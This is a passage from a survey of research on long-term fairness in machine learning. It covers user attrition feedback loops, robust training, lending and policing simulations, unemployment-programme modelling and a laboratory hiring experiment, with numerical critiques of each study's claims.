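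## Theory: when people stop using the system

In the models so far, people keep applying however badly a lender treats them, but in practice they can give up. Someone whose speech recogniser keeps mishearing them may stop using it, and the company then collects less speech like theirs. When engineers retrain the recogniser on the remaining data, it gets worse for that person's group, and more of the group leaves. Each group's share of users can change this way even if nobody's skills, habits or accent do.

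### Optimising for current users

Raab illustrates the problem with a firm that recommends videos to two groups with different tastes. Let $v_g$ be the quality of recommendations for group $g$, which is the group's loss with the sign reversed. The firm can choose any two qualities whose squares add up to at most 1, so beyond a certain point it can only serve one group better by serving the other worse. The share of each group that uses the service is

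$$\rho_g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(v_g-0.62)}}$$

Participation is 17% at a quality of 0.54, 50% at 0.62 and 83% at 0.70. The firm wants to maximise total value, $\rho_1v_1+\rho_2v_2$, which is the same as minimising total loss. In each round it treats participation as fixed and chooses the best qualities for the users it has. The table shows this process for two equally large groups, starting with a slight advantage for group 1.

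| Round | Quality, group 1 / group 2 | Participation, group 1 / group 2 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 / 0.66 | 93% / 70% | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 97% / 40% | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.93 / 0.38 | 100% / 1% | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1.00 / 0.01 | 100% / 0% | 1.00 |

The first retraining slightly raises total value for the existing users, from 1.159 to 1.162. Then group 2's participation falls from 70% to 40%, and total value drops to 1.02. Serving both groups equally, at a quality of 0.71, would have kept 85% of each and achieved a total value of 1.20. A firm that started with exactly equal quality would stay there, but any small imbalance roughly doubles each round.

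This firm has no fairness constraint. One requiring equal losses would have kept it at the best policy, even though it is present-normative. This works only if the firm can serve both groups well enough to keep them. If the squares of the two qualities could add up to only 0.6, equal service would keep 19% of each group, for a total of 0.21, while serving one group alone would give a total of 0.74.

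### How average-loss training shrinks a group

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied the same loop in systems that engineers retrain to minimise average loss. If group $g$ has $N_g$ users and loss $R_g$, its size in the next round is

$$N_g' = N_g\,\nu(R_g) + b_g$$

where $\nu$ is the share of users who stay, which falls as loss rises, and $b_g$ is the number of newcomers. With constant retention, a group settles at $b_g/(1-\nu)$ users. Small differences in retention therefore matter a great deal when retention is high. With 1,000 newcomers per round, a group that keeps 99% of its users grows to 100,000, while one that keeps 50% stops at 2,000. The second group hasn't died out, but it supplies only 2% of the training data.

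Equal treatment at the start does not prevent this. In one of their examples, a system must choose a single number for everyone. The ideal number is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, and a user's loss is the squared distance from their ideal. With equal groups, the choice that minimises average loss is 0, which is equally bad for both. But if the share of users who stay is $e^{-R}$, a small lead in numbers grows by about 10% a round. The larger group pulls the choice towards its own ideal and keeps more of its users, until the system serves that group almost perfectly. A less steep retention curve could make the equal outcome stable, so a small lead does not always grow.

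They also simulated a classification task in which one rule works well for both groups, but the best rule for either group alone is no better than chance for the other. Each group gained 1,000 newcomers per round. Random variation eventually gave one group a lead, and in most runs, accuracy for the other group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

### Training for the worst case

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy does not require anyone to know who belongs to which group. Engineers decide on the smallest group they want to protect, say 20% of users. They then minimise the worst average loss over all distributions within a certain distance of the current data, and make that distance large enough to include any group of at least that size. This amounts to minimising

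$$C\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)^2\big]}+\eta$$

where $C$ is larger if the protected group is smaller, and $\eta$ is a cut-off. Losses below $\eta$ have no influence on the model, and losses above it count more the larger they are. Suppose 90 users have a loss of 0.1 and ten have a loss of 0.9. A change that lowers the first figure to 0.08 and raises the second to 1.0 improves the average, from 0.18 to 0.172. With $\eta$ at 0.5, only the ten badly served users count, so worst-case training would reject the change.

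If worst-case loss stays low enough in every round, no group's share falls below the chosen minimum, provided its share of newcomers is also above that minimum. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to check in practice. In their simulation, worst-case training kept accuracy at about 80%, and even a group that made up 1% of users got 75%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method with people, using autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained five systems with each method, varying the share of African-American English from 10% to 90%. Each of 1,000 online workers used one system to retype ten tweets in one of the dialects, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers then used these answers in the equation for group sizes. For African-American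 English, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, while slightly lowering both for Standard American English. If those retention rates stayed constant, the African-American English group would end up twice as large as under the other method.

The experiment shows that better predictions can make people more willing to continue, but nobody quit over successive rounds. The researchers assigned the dialects, so the workers may not have typed as they normally would. Other experiments have addressed the separate question of whether people quit systems they find unfair.

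Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the users with the highest losses may not belong to the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination. These users may not even form a real group, since noisy data or sabotage can also produce high losses.

Raab classes this method as present-normative too, although he writes that distributional robustness "straddles the boundary" with methods that account for dynamics. The engineers allow for next round's users to differ from this round's, but they don't model how their own choice will change who stays. They set a norm of low loss for the worst-served group and apply it to distributions near the current one. The method can still prevent a group from shrinking, because it limits the loss that drives people away.

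### Which fairness criteria keep groups in balance

In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) used the same equation for group sizes to compare fairness constraints. In their model, a decision-maker chooses a cut-off for each group to minimise total errors in the current round, subject to a constraint. They examined a common cut-off, demographic parity, and a version of equal opportunity that equalises acceptance rates among unqualified people.

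If people leave because of errors, all three constraints make an imbalance between the groups grow. Zhang and colleagues prove this for groups whose features stay fixed and which start out growing, with sizes proportional to their numbers of newcomers. Once one group retains more of its users than the other, the gap in retention widens every round until the process settles. They get the same result if people leave when their group has too few qualified members accepted relative to unqualified ones. The two cases are closely related, because the share of a group that is qualified and accepted, minus the share that is unqualified and accepted, equals the group's qualification rate minus its error rate.

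The loop arises because each constraint ties the two cut-offs together. If the groups need different cut-offs, the decision-maker compromises, giving the larger group more weight. With separate cut-offs and no constraint, each group would get the cut-off that suits it best, whatever its size.

Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B need a doctor, and a health app can tell perfectly which users do. Each group gains 1,000 newcomers per round. Nine in ten correctly advised users stay, and everyone who gets wrong advice leaves. Under demographic parity, if A has slightly more users, the app makes the fewest errors by sending 60% of each group to a doctor, so 30% of B get false alarms. Group A grows to 10,000 users and B to about 2,700. Without the constraint, both would reach 10,000. With less accurate predictions, the cut-offs would shift towards A's ideal gradually rather than all at once.

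Zhang and colleagues propose equalising whatever drives people to leave. If people leave because of errors, the right criterion is *equalised loss*, which requires the same error rate in both groups. The same share of each group then stays, and the ratio of the groups' sizes settles at the ratio of their numbers of newcomers. In the health app, perfect advice for everyone satisfies equalised loss.

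Equalised loss can keep the ratio between the groups constant without helping the smaller one. Suppose the app can't get below a 20% error rate for B. Equalised loss then forces it to make errors for 20% of A as well, and both groups settle at about 3,600 users. Without the constraint, B would be just as large and A would have 10,000. Egalitarian fairness has the same weakness in Valdrighi and colleagues' lending model. Worst-case training avoids it because making A's service worse doesn't lower the highest loss.

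The best criterion also depends on why people leave. If applicants stop applying because a lender refuses them, retention depends on the acceptance rate. Demographic parity equalises acceptance rates and therefore retention, so it would keep the lender's applicants in balance, although it unbalanced the health app's users. A simulator of repeated lending also includes falling application rates.

For more complicated cases, Zhang and colleagues suggest writing down how arrivals and departures depend on the cut-offs, finding the sizes at which the groups would settle under each pair of cut-offs, and choosing a pair that keeps the ratio of group sizes closest to the ratio of newcomers. These cut-offs may be unfair at first, because they are chosen only for their long-run effect. The method also needs a good model of why people leave. In their test on US income data, Zhang and colleagues had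 to assume the departure rule because the dataset does not record departures.

### What the remaining users can't show

The health app satisfies demographic parity exactly while group B shrinks to about a fifth of the app's users. An auditor who compared only the rates at which it sends each group to a doctor would find nothing wrong.

Departures can also make a real violation disappear from the data. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for group A. In group B, it gets 5% wrong for 70 people and 40% wrong for the other 30, who have stronger accents. B's average error rate is 15.5%, so the system violates equalised loss by 10.5 percentage points. If those 30 people leave, the measured gap falls to zero, although the recogniser hasn't improved for anyone. The engineers may conclude that their last update fixed the problem. To find the missing users, they would have to track departures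 by group or test the system on people who don't use it. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that no algorithm can control a group's loss once the group has almost vanished from the samples, so retraining on current data cannot help.

The share of users who receive a recommendation can rise even as a group disappears. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) uses a version of Pagan and colleagues' simulated platform, where users who get no recommendation leave and newcomers resemble those already there. The platform starts with 495 users in group 1 and 505 in group 2, and recommends content to 40% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. If it decided on all its users at once in each round, group 1's share of users would fall from 49.5% to about 26% in ten rounds, while the share of all users who receive a recommendation would rise from 45% to 47%. The gap between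 the groups' rates would stay at ten points throughout, so it would not show that group 1 was disappearing.

### When creators can leave too

Recommender systems also depend on the people who make the content. De Pasquale and colleagues treat such a system as a control problem, in which each recommendation affects who will be on the platform later. In one example, two groups of 100 users each like Creator 1, and a third group of ten likes Creator 2. A platform that shows everyone their favourite gives Creator 2 less than 5% of the audience, and creators tend to leave if they get less than 10%. If Creator 2 leaves, the best content for the third group is worth 0.2 per person, down from 0.9.

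A minimum audience for every creator can prevent this, but the platform must then also promote Creator 3, whose content hardly anyone wants. Setting the minimum in proportion to how much users value each creator's work keeps Creator 2 without promoting Creator 3. Either rule can use current data alone, but setting the minimum high enough requires knowing roughly when creators leave.

The fairness rule in this example protects a small group at a modest loss to a larger one, but it doesn't raise the total. To give 12% of the audience to Creator 2, the platform must show less suitable content to about 15 people in the second group, who lose 7.6 in total. Creator 2 then has an 88% chance of staying, which is worth about 6.2 to the third group. This supports a narrower claim than the one De Pasquale and colleagues make, that fairness over time can improve a platform's overall performance. They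 describe their simulations as intentionally simple and note that validated models of these dynamics are scarce.

The case for a gain in total value is stronger if a larger pool of creators produces better content. *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (Kiyohara, Yao and Dean, 2025) models platforms where satisfied viewers attract creators and more creators improve what viewers see. In this model, a short-sighted policy, which shows viewers the best content available now, is optimal if quality and participation respond linearly and in the same way for every group. It can fail if some kinds of content have more room to improve than others. If science videos would rise in value from 0.4 to 0.9 with enough creators, while sports videos stay at 0.6, a short-sighted platform keeps showing sports and never discovers that science could become more valuable. In one simulation,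 the short-sighted policy eventually did worse than recommending at random.

The results were less pessimistic when Kiyohara and colleagues used real viewing data. From records of 1,411 viewers and 3,326 videos, they estimated what people like and how much a larger choice of videos would improve recommendations. This time the short-sighted policy beat random recommendations and came close to a policy that looked ahead to future participation. A mixture of the two did best. The test shows that ignoring participation can do little harm when tastes are realistic, but it can't establish how much harm it does on a real platform, because the researchers still had to assume how viewers and creators join and leave.

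## Simulations of fairness rules over many rounds

The models in the previous sections are simple enough to solve because each lets people respond in only one or two ways. A simulation can combine several responses, replace the lender's fixed rule with a learning algorithm and run for thousands of rounds. For example, in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate loan applicants who may give up because of repeated unjust refusals and what they see happen to their peers.

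However, whoever writes a simulation also decides how its population responds. If the code lowers a borrower's credit score by a certain amount after a default, a longer run shows what follows from that assumption but not whether it is true. *FairSense* (2025), which presents a tool for such simulations, calls them "what-if" analysis. Checking one fully would require deploying a real system in every possible configuration and recording what happened. The paper instead compares its lending results with Liu and colleagues' analysis of the same dataset. Both favour a profit-maximising lender over one that must satisfy equal opportunity, but agreement between two models doesn't show how real borrowers respond.

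### Lending beyond the first round

In *Fairness Is Not Static*, D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) argued for simulation. They simulated three problems (bank loans, college admissions and the allocation of attention) over many steps, where other researchers had mostly studied a single step. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes the software and the lending results.

The lending simulation extends Liu and colleagues' model of two groups whose credit scores change with repayments and defaults. The bank now learns its cut-offs from its past loans, and people can reapply. One version of the bank maximises profit, and the other does so subject to equal opportunity.

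The bank under equal opportunity sometimes set a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group than the profit-maximising bank did. More of the group's borrowers defaulted, and the gap in credit scores ended up wider. But Srinivasan reports that the group also received many more loans, so the constraint backfired if one measures credit scores, but not if one measures access to credit. In Liu and colleagues' one-round simulation, equal opportunity and the unconstrained policy had similar effects on Black borrowers' scores. The difference suggests that harm can build up through repeated lending, although the two simulations differ in more than the number of rounds.

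The other finding is that equal opportunity can hold in every round and fail over the whole period. Suppose a lender is strict in one year and lenient in the next, while the number of qualified applicants changes:

| | Qualified applicants accepted in A | Qualified applicants accepted in B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 270 of 300 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
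| Both years | 320 of 400 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

Most of B's qualified members applied in the strict year. An auditor who checks each year separately finds no violation, but one who pools the two years finds a gap of 20 percentage points. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. The paradox cannot arise in a one-round model, and the definition of equal opportunity does not specify which period to measure over.

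### A simulator in which applicants respond

In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a lending simulator in which people also change how often they apply. It contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on US census records. Men start out $13,200 richer on average. Loans average about $30,000, and a borrower who repays gains 17% of the loan. Wealth stays the same for borrowers who default and applicants the lender refuses. Each person has a fixed chance of defaulting, between 5% and 25%, and the spread of risk is the same for men and women.

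In the simulation, groups apply for loans more often if they are richer than average or have recently had loans approved. Being 10% richer than average raises a group's base application rate by 20%. The poorer group therefore applies less, receives fewer loans and falls further behind, even if the lender treats every application alike. When the lender approved every application, men's wealth grew about ten times as fast as women's.

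Palit and colleagues compared three learning algorithms. The first, policy gradient, adjusts its lending rule by trial and error and treats the population as fixed. The second, a performative version of policy gradient, also estimates how changing the rule will affect future applications. The third, soft actor-critic, is another standard method that doesn't model how applications respond to the rule. Each algorithm learned for 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds, then ran for 3,000 more while continuing to learn.

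The lender's reward combined profit with a fairness term. For equal opportunity, this term penalised a difference in approval rates between creditworthy men and creditworthy women, where "creditworthy" meant having a high predicted income at the start. The alternative penalised the difference in the groups' average wealth. In both cases, the weight on fairness rose while the gap exceeded a set limit and fell once it was within the limit. A further variant kept the weight on the wealth gap fixed. These are the results for the performative learner:

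| Fairness term | Profit, compared with pursuing profit alone | Final wealth gap | Loans per man / woman | Men / women who never received a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $1.18 million | Not reported | Not reported |
| Equal opportunity | 99% | $1.09 million | 318 / 80 | 24% / 21% |
| Wealth gap, adjustable weight | 17% | $72,000 | 243 / 227 | 0% / 0% |
| Wealth gap, fixed weight | 65% | $46,500 | 174 / 161 | 1% / 1% |

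Under equal opportunity, the lender met the limit so early that the weight on fairness fell to its minimum within 40 episodes. It then behaved much like a lender that pursued only profit. It approved 65% of applications from each group, but men filed almost four times as many as women. Palit and colleagues also tried versions that rewarded the sum of the two approval rates or the lower of them. Across all three versions, 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan. The share of women who received a loan in a given episode peaked at 5% to 7% and then fell to between 1.8% and 5%.

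The final gap was about as large without the constraint, so this differs from the delayed-impact result, which Palit and colleagues say it reproduces. That result concerns constraints that cause harm an unconstrained lender would have avoided. Here, equal opportunity held while the underlying gap grew, so the constraint failed to achieve long-term fairness but did not backfire.

The claim that the lender can close the wealth gap and keep two-thirds of maximal profit applies only to the fixed weight, which Palit and colleagues chose after seeing how the adjustable weights behaved in training. With the adjustable weight, the lender kept about a sixth of maximal profit. The $72,000 average gap also understates the gaps within runs, because men finished ahead in some runs and women in others, and these gaps partly cancelled out. The average gap within a run, whichever group was ahead, was $252,000,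 still less than a quarter of the gap under equal opportunity.

The choice of what to equalise mattered more than whether the lender modelled the population's response. When the fairness term penalised the wealth gap, soft actor-critic, which does not model that response, ended with a gap of $8,000 and earned about 70% of maximal profit. Under equal opportunity, its gap was $1.51 million. Palit and colleagues set this learner aside as a baseline because it settled on nearly the same cut-off under most fairness terms. Its $8,000 gap is still a counterexample to their claim that long-term equity requires a learner that models the response.

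A fairness term that measured wealth did not guarantee equality, either. When the term rewarded increases in the poorer group's wealth instead of penalising the gap, women overtook men under the performative lender. The simulator's feedback then favoured women, who finished $3.08 million ahead. The corresponding version of equal opportunity left a gap of only $208,000, although its size and direction varied widely between runs.

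### What if default made borrowers poorer?

Liu and colleagues' outcome curve turns down because defaults lower scores. In Eutopia, no loan can make anyone poorer, so more lending always raises a group's expected wealth. The simulator therefore cannot test whether a constraint causes harm through over-lending. This design also favours the lender with the adjustable wealth-gap weight, which approved three quarters of applications and had a default rate close to the population average.

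Adding a loss on default would not necessarily change the results. Suppose that a default cost twice as much as a repayment earned, as in Liu and colleagues' simulation. The borrower would gain 17% of the loan by repaying and lose 34% by defaulting. Even the riskiest people in Eutopia repay 75% of the time, so their expected change in wealth would be

$$0.75 \times 17\% - 0.25 \times 34\% = 4.25\%$$

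of the loan. A default would have to cost more than three times what a repayment earns before lending to them did harm on average. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the harmful loans go to people whose chance of repaying is below two thirds, and Eutopia has no such people. A proper test would therefore need riskier borrowers as well as a loss on default. With both changes, a lender could narrow the wealth gap by making harmful loans to the richer group.

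Palit and colleagues tested the adjustable wealth-gap weight with different strengths of population response, meaning how much a repaid loan adds to wealth and how much an approval encourages further applications. Halving the strength reduced the average gap within a run from $252,000 to $96,000. Doubling it raised the average gap to $1.2 million, though the gap stayed small in some runs. The researchers did not repeat the test for equal opportunity, so it is unclear how the two rules compare under a stronger response.

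The direction of the response may matter even more. If poorer people applied more often because they needed credit more, a lender that approved everyone would narrow the gap, since every loan in Eutopia raises the borrower's expected wealth. Equal approval rates could then help close the gap instead of letting it grow.

### Estimating the response from unemployment records

Researchers can make fewer assumptions if they have records of how earlier decisions affected people. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, used Swiss employment-service records from 2003 to estimate the effects of decisions and simulate a new way of allocating training. Their simulation covers only one round.

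Some employment services predict who will remain unemployed for a long time and use the predictions to decide whom to help. In the Swiss data, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men remained unemployed for at least a year, a gap of 3.9 percentage points. Zezulka and Genin wanted to know how this gap would change if the service assigned people to programmes differently. They show that, under certain assumptions, the new rate of long-term unemployment in group $a$ is

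$$P_{\text{post}}(Y{=}1 \mid a) = \sum_{x,d} P_{\text{pre}}(Y{=}1 \mid a,x,d)\;P_{\text{pre}}(x \mid a)\;P_{\text{post}}(d \mid a,x)$$

Here $x$ stands for a person's features and $d$ for the programme. The first two terms describe how people fare in each programme and how common each kind of person is, and both come from existing records. The last term describes who gets which programme and comes from the proposed policy. Suppose that 60% of a certain kind of jobseeker remain unemployed without training and 50% with it. If a new policy raises the share who receive training from 10% to 50%, their rate of long-term unemployment falls from 59% to 55%.

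The records contain each person's outcome only under the programme they attended. Zezulka and Genin estimated the other outcomes by combining a model that predicts outcomes with one that predicts who attends which programme. The second model helps correct errors in the first, and the estimate can still be sound if only one of them has the right form. On average, vocational training and computer courses each lowered the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points, while job-search programmes raised it by about three.

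The method assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the caseworker's choice and the outcome. It also assumes that programmes stay as effective as they were, that the policy only sends people to programmes that similar people have attended before, and that the mix of people who become unemployed stays the same. This last assumption excludes the changes in qualification and participation that are central to most of the models in the previous sections. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that it is not strictly true, but hope that the error is small because far more people are employed than unemployed.

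The simulations compared two policies. The first, based on practice in Flanders, Belgium, prioritises people with the highest predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The second, based on an Austrian proposal, prioritises people in the middle of the risk distribution. The table shows the gap between women's and men's long-term unemployment rates, in percentage points, when each person receives the most effective programme that still has places.

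| Policy and number of places | No constraint | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian-style, existing places | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Belgian-style, five times as many | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Austrian-style, existing places | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Austrian-style, five times as many | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Both fairness constraints backfired under both policies. The constraints applied to the risk predictions and lowered women's scores to make them more like men's, which gave women less priority for effective programmes. With five times as many places, equal opportunity raised women's long-term unemployment under the Belgian-style policy from 35.1% to 36.2% and lowered men's from 34.2% to 33.2%. Both groups still did better than before the policy.

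In Zezulka and Genin's results, the overall unemployment rate under the constraints was within about 0.1 percentage points of the unconstrained rate in every comparison. The constraints mostly shifted the benefit from women to men. These results don't support their further claim that the constraints undermine efforts to lower unemployment overall.

The finding about the gap is more robust. The constraints also widened the gap when the simulation assigned programmes at random, to represent caseworkers who cannot tell what will help each client. With the existing number of places, however, the differences were all below one percentage point. They were larger with five times as many places, but that result depends on the programmes remaining as effective after expansion. Extra places would do less good if a course mainly helps its graduates take jobs that other people would have got.

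### Do outcome-based criteria undermine themselves?

Zezulka and Genin argue that some fairness criteria fail because of the change a policy is meant to produce. For example, an employment service predicts who will remain unemployed so that it can help them find work. If the service succeeds, some of its predictions will turn out to be false. Any criterion that compares predictions with outcomes may then no longer hold, even if the model satisfied it exactly in training.

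This applies to equalized odds and to *sufficiency*, which requires people with the same score to have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. Suppose the service marks 100 women and 100 men as high-risk, and 60 of each would remain unemployed without help, so sufficiency holds. The service then trains all 200. If the training helps 20 of the women and 10 of the men find work, 40 women and 50 men remain unemployed. Sufficiency no longer holds, although everyone is at least as well off as before.

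The argument builds on Mishler and Dalmasso's result that changed decisions can break equalized odds. Zezulka and Genin make the stronger claim that satisfying either criterion in training "necessitates" violating it after deployment. But in the example, sufficiency would still hold if the training program had helped 15 people in each group. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (Zezulka and Genin, 2023), an earlier version of the argument, says more accurately that satisfying the criteria in training "virtually ensures" a later violation.

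Demographic parity avoids this problem, but Zezulka and Genin point out that a criterion can be stable without showing whether inequality has grown. In their simulation, imposing demographic parity on the predictions left a wider gap in unemployment than imposing no fairness constraint. They propose comparing the inequality itself before and after a policy, which they call *prospective fairness*.

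### How quickly gaps move

A measurement of fairness may also go out of date because the gap was already changing before anyone imposed a constraint. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, measured how quickly this happened under three ways of assigning police officers in Baltimore, none of which included a fairness constraint.

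Two of the algorithms represent traditional hot-spot policing. They estimate the density of past crimes in each area, one from the last month of records and the other from at least a year. The third, PredPol, also assumes that each crime temporarily makes others nearby more likely. The simulation used real crime records and ran for 300 days from January 1, 2019. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, so one officer would detect half of the crimes there and three would detect 87.5%. Detected crimes then entered the data the algorithm used to assign officers the next day.

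Semsar and colleagues tested eight settings that differed in the number of officers, the types of crime, and whether the data also included crimes that residents reported. They measured differences between Black and White neighbourhoods and unevenness across all neighbourhoods.

| Number of settings out of eight in which | PredPol | One-month hot spots | Long-term hot spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police numbers became more uneven across neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
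| The racial gap in average police share widened | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The racial gap in police relative to crime widened | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol had the smallest racial gap in police share in five of the eight settings, and the smallest gap relative to crime in six. But unevenness generally grew faster under PredPol than under long-term hot spots, where it changed most slowly in six settings. A city that compared the algorithms after a few weeks might choose PredPol and later find that it had become the less even option. Semsar and colleagues suggest that the ranking could change in a longer simulation, but they did not run one.

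A shrinking racial gap did not always mean lasting improvement. Whenever a gap narrowed, the algorithm had first sent more police to one group's neighbourhoods and was shifting them towards the other's, so the gap could pass through zero and grow again in the opposite direction. Pokharel and colleagues also warn against treating parity as an end point, because in their model chance keeps creating new gaps.

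The direction of the shift depended on the data. PredPol moved police towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but when it used all crimes, it moved them towards White neighbourhoods in most settings. An earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland had found a shift towards minority and low-income neighbourhoods, so a correction designed for Oakland might move police in the wrong direction in Baltimore.

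These speeds depend on the assumption that police presence affects which crimes are recorded but not how many crimes people commit. Semsar and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. If patrols deterred crime, heavily patrolled neighbourhoods would produce fewer new records, which could slow the feedback loop. If officers looked harder for crime in places the algorithm marked as risky, the loop could speed up. The simulation also treats the city's records as a complete list of crimes, although past policing affected which crimes were recorded.

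### Which conclusions survive a change of assumption

| Study | What responds to decisions | What stays fixed | A change that could alter the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Amour and colleagues | Credit scores, which rise after repayment and fall after default | How often people apply | Defaults do little damage to scores |
| Palit and colleagues | Wealth, which rises after repayment, and application rates | Each person's risk of default | Poorer groups apply more often |
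| Zezulka and Genin | Whether people find work | Who becomes unemployed, and how well programmes work | Trained jobseekers displace others |
| Semsar and colleagues | Which crimes enter the records | The crimes that people commit | Patrols deter crime |

In D'Amour and colleagues' lending simulation, equal opportunity produced a wider gap in credit scores than pursuing profit alone. In Eutopia, the other lending simulation, it made little difference to the gap in wealth. One plausible reason is that borrowers have something to lose from a bad loan only in the first simulation. But the two simulations also measure different outcomes and make different assumptions about who applies, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of default. Whether equal opportunity backfires over many rounds therefore depends on the model.

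Both still support the weaker conclusion that a lender can satisfy equal opportunity in every round without closing the underlying gap. The Swiss study, which estimated effects from real records, also found that constraining predictions can leave a wider gap in outcomes even when extra help makes no one worse off.

A rule that considers only the current round can succeed under other assumptions. *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (2024) studies institutions that choose among applicants, where selecting more people from an under-represented group encourages more of the group to apply later. In each round, an institution balances the scores of the applicants it selects against how far the group's share is from a fixed target. When both groups have the same distribution of scores and there is only one institution, the group's share converges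 to the target even though the institution doesn't predict how applicants will respond. When several institutions compete for the same applicants, the paper finds that success depends on careful design of the feedback. Applicants in Eutopia also respond to encouragement, but richer groups there apply more as well, so equal approval rates did not stop women's applications from falling behind.

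## Experiments with human participants

The models and simulations in the previous sections assume how people respond to decisions. In experiments, researchers can observe the response directly by changing a rule for some participants, holding everything else fixed and paying people according to their choices. The results support part of the theory. People invest more in skills when they expect a return, and they are more likely to give up on a lender that often refuses them. Most of the models also assume that lenders and employers keep up with changes in a group's behaviour, but in the laboratory, employers' beliefs lagged well behind those changes.

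### A hiring game with two stable outcomes

Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, created discrimination between two groups that differed only in their history, and then tried to remove it. Participants played either firms or workers, and each worker was randomly labelled green or purple. In every round, a worker decided whether to invest in training while a firm, which could see only the worker's colour, decided whether to hire. These were the payoffs when training cost 200 tokens, with each token worth one cent:

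| | Firm hires | Firm does not hire |
|---|---|---|
| Worker invests | Worker 1,600, firm 1,600 | Worker 800, firm 1,200 |
| Worker does not invest | Worker 1,400, firm 400 | Worker 1,200, firm 1,200 |

Both players do best if the worker invests and the firm hires. But investing is worthwhile only if the chance of being hired is at least two thirds, and hiring is worthwhile only if the chance that the worker has invested is at least two thirds. If workers and firms both expect less than this of each other, workers don't invest, firms don't hire, and their expectations prove correct.

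The experiment had 268 participants in 15 sessions, each with four stages. For the first ten rounds, training cost purple workers 600 tokens, so investing in it always lost them money. In the next ten, it cost everyone 200. In the third stage, firms received a subsidy for each purple worker they hired, whether or not the worker had invested. In the last ten rounds, firms no longer received the subsidy.

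Dianat and colleagues tested three subsidies. The first paid 200 tokens per hire for ten rounds, which made hiring worthwhile if at least half of purple workers invested. The second paid 900 tokens per hire for ten rounds, which made hiring the better choice whatever the worker did. The third paid 200 tokens per hire for 20 rounds. The table shows the percentage of green and purple workers whom firms hired and the percentage who invested.

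| Stage | Hired, 200 tokens (green / purple) | Hired, 900 tokens | Hired, 200 tokens for longer | Invested, 200 tokens (green / purple) | Invested, 900 tokens | Invested, 200 tokens for longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal costs | 91 / 14 | 90 / 17 | 84 / 10 | 90 / 7 | 92 / 14 | 88 / 5 |
| Equal costs | 89 / 52 | 90 / 54 | 83 / 63 | 86 / 50 | 89 / 58 | 83 / 75 |
| Subsidy in force | 73 / 70 | 72 / 86 | 69 / 85 | 76 / 65 | 78 / 69 | 74 / 88 |
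| Subsidy removed | 72 / 42 | 78 / 52 | 71 / 63 | 80 / 48 | 83 / 59 | 80 / 67 |

Equalising costs removed only part of the gap. Although purple workers' situation was now identical to green workers', firms were still 20 to 37 percentage points less likely to hire purple workers than green ones. This supports a conclusion of both Coate and Loury's model and Raab and Liu's, that groups with no inherent differences can stay unequal because of different starting conditions.

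Each subsidy closed or reversed the hiring gap while it lasted. Some of that change came from firms hiring fewer green workers. With a subsidy of 200 tokens for ten rounds, the gap shrank from 37 percentage points to 3. The share of purple workers hired rose by 18 points, while the share of green workers hired fell by 16, even though the payoffs from green workers had not changed.

When the subsidy ended, most of the gap came back. Even the 900-token subsidy had no lasting effect, although, like the conditions that had created the discrimination, it gave one side an overwhelming reason to act in a particular way for ten rounds.

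Dianat and colleagues see the longer subsidy as a partial exception because the hiring gap fell from 20 points before it to 8 after it. The smaller gap is weaker evidence of a lasting benefit than it appears, because it came only from firms hiring fewer green workers. Firms hired 63% of purple workers both before and after the subsidy, and purple workers' investment fell from 75% to 67%. These sessions also had the least discrimination to begin with.

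Dianat and colleagues write that the two shorter subsidies backfired, because firms ended up hiring fewer purple workers than before. But every session included a subsidy, so the experiment does not show what would have happened without one. Firms' hiring of green workers also fell by 12 to 17 points between the second stage and the last, so something other than the subsidy may have reduced hiring in general. If so, the steady 63% in the longer sessions could be a relative gain for purple workers.

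### Why firms went back to discriminating

In every round, Dianat and colleagues also paid firms to estimate how likely their worker was to have invested in training. Firms' estimates for purple workers rose after the first stage and then stayed fairly flat, even as the subsidy drew more of them into training. Firms hired purple workers because of the subsidy, without becoming much more confident that they had invested.

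To separate the two motives, Dianat and colleagues took the beliefs that firms reported during the subsidy and worked out how often those firms would have hired purple workers without it. The answers come close to what firms did once the subsidy was gone:

| Subsidy | Would have hired without it, given their beliefs | Hired after it ended |
|---|---|---|
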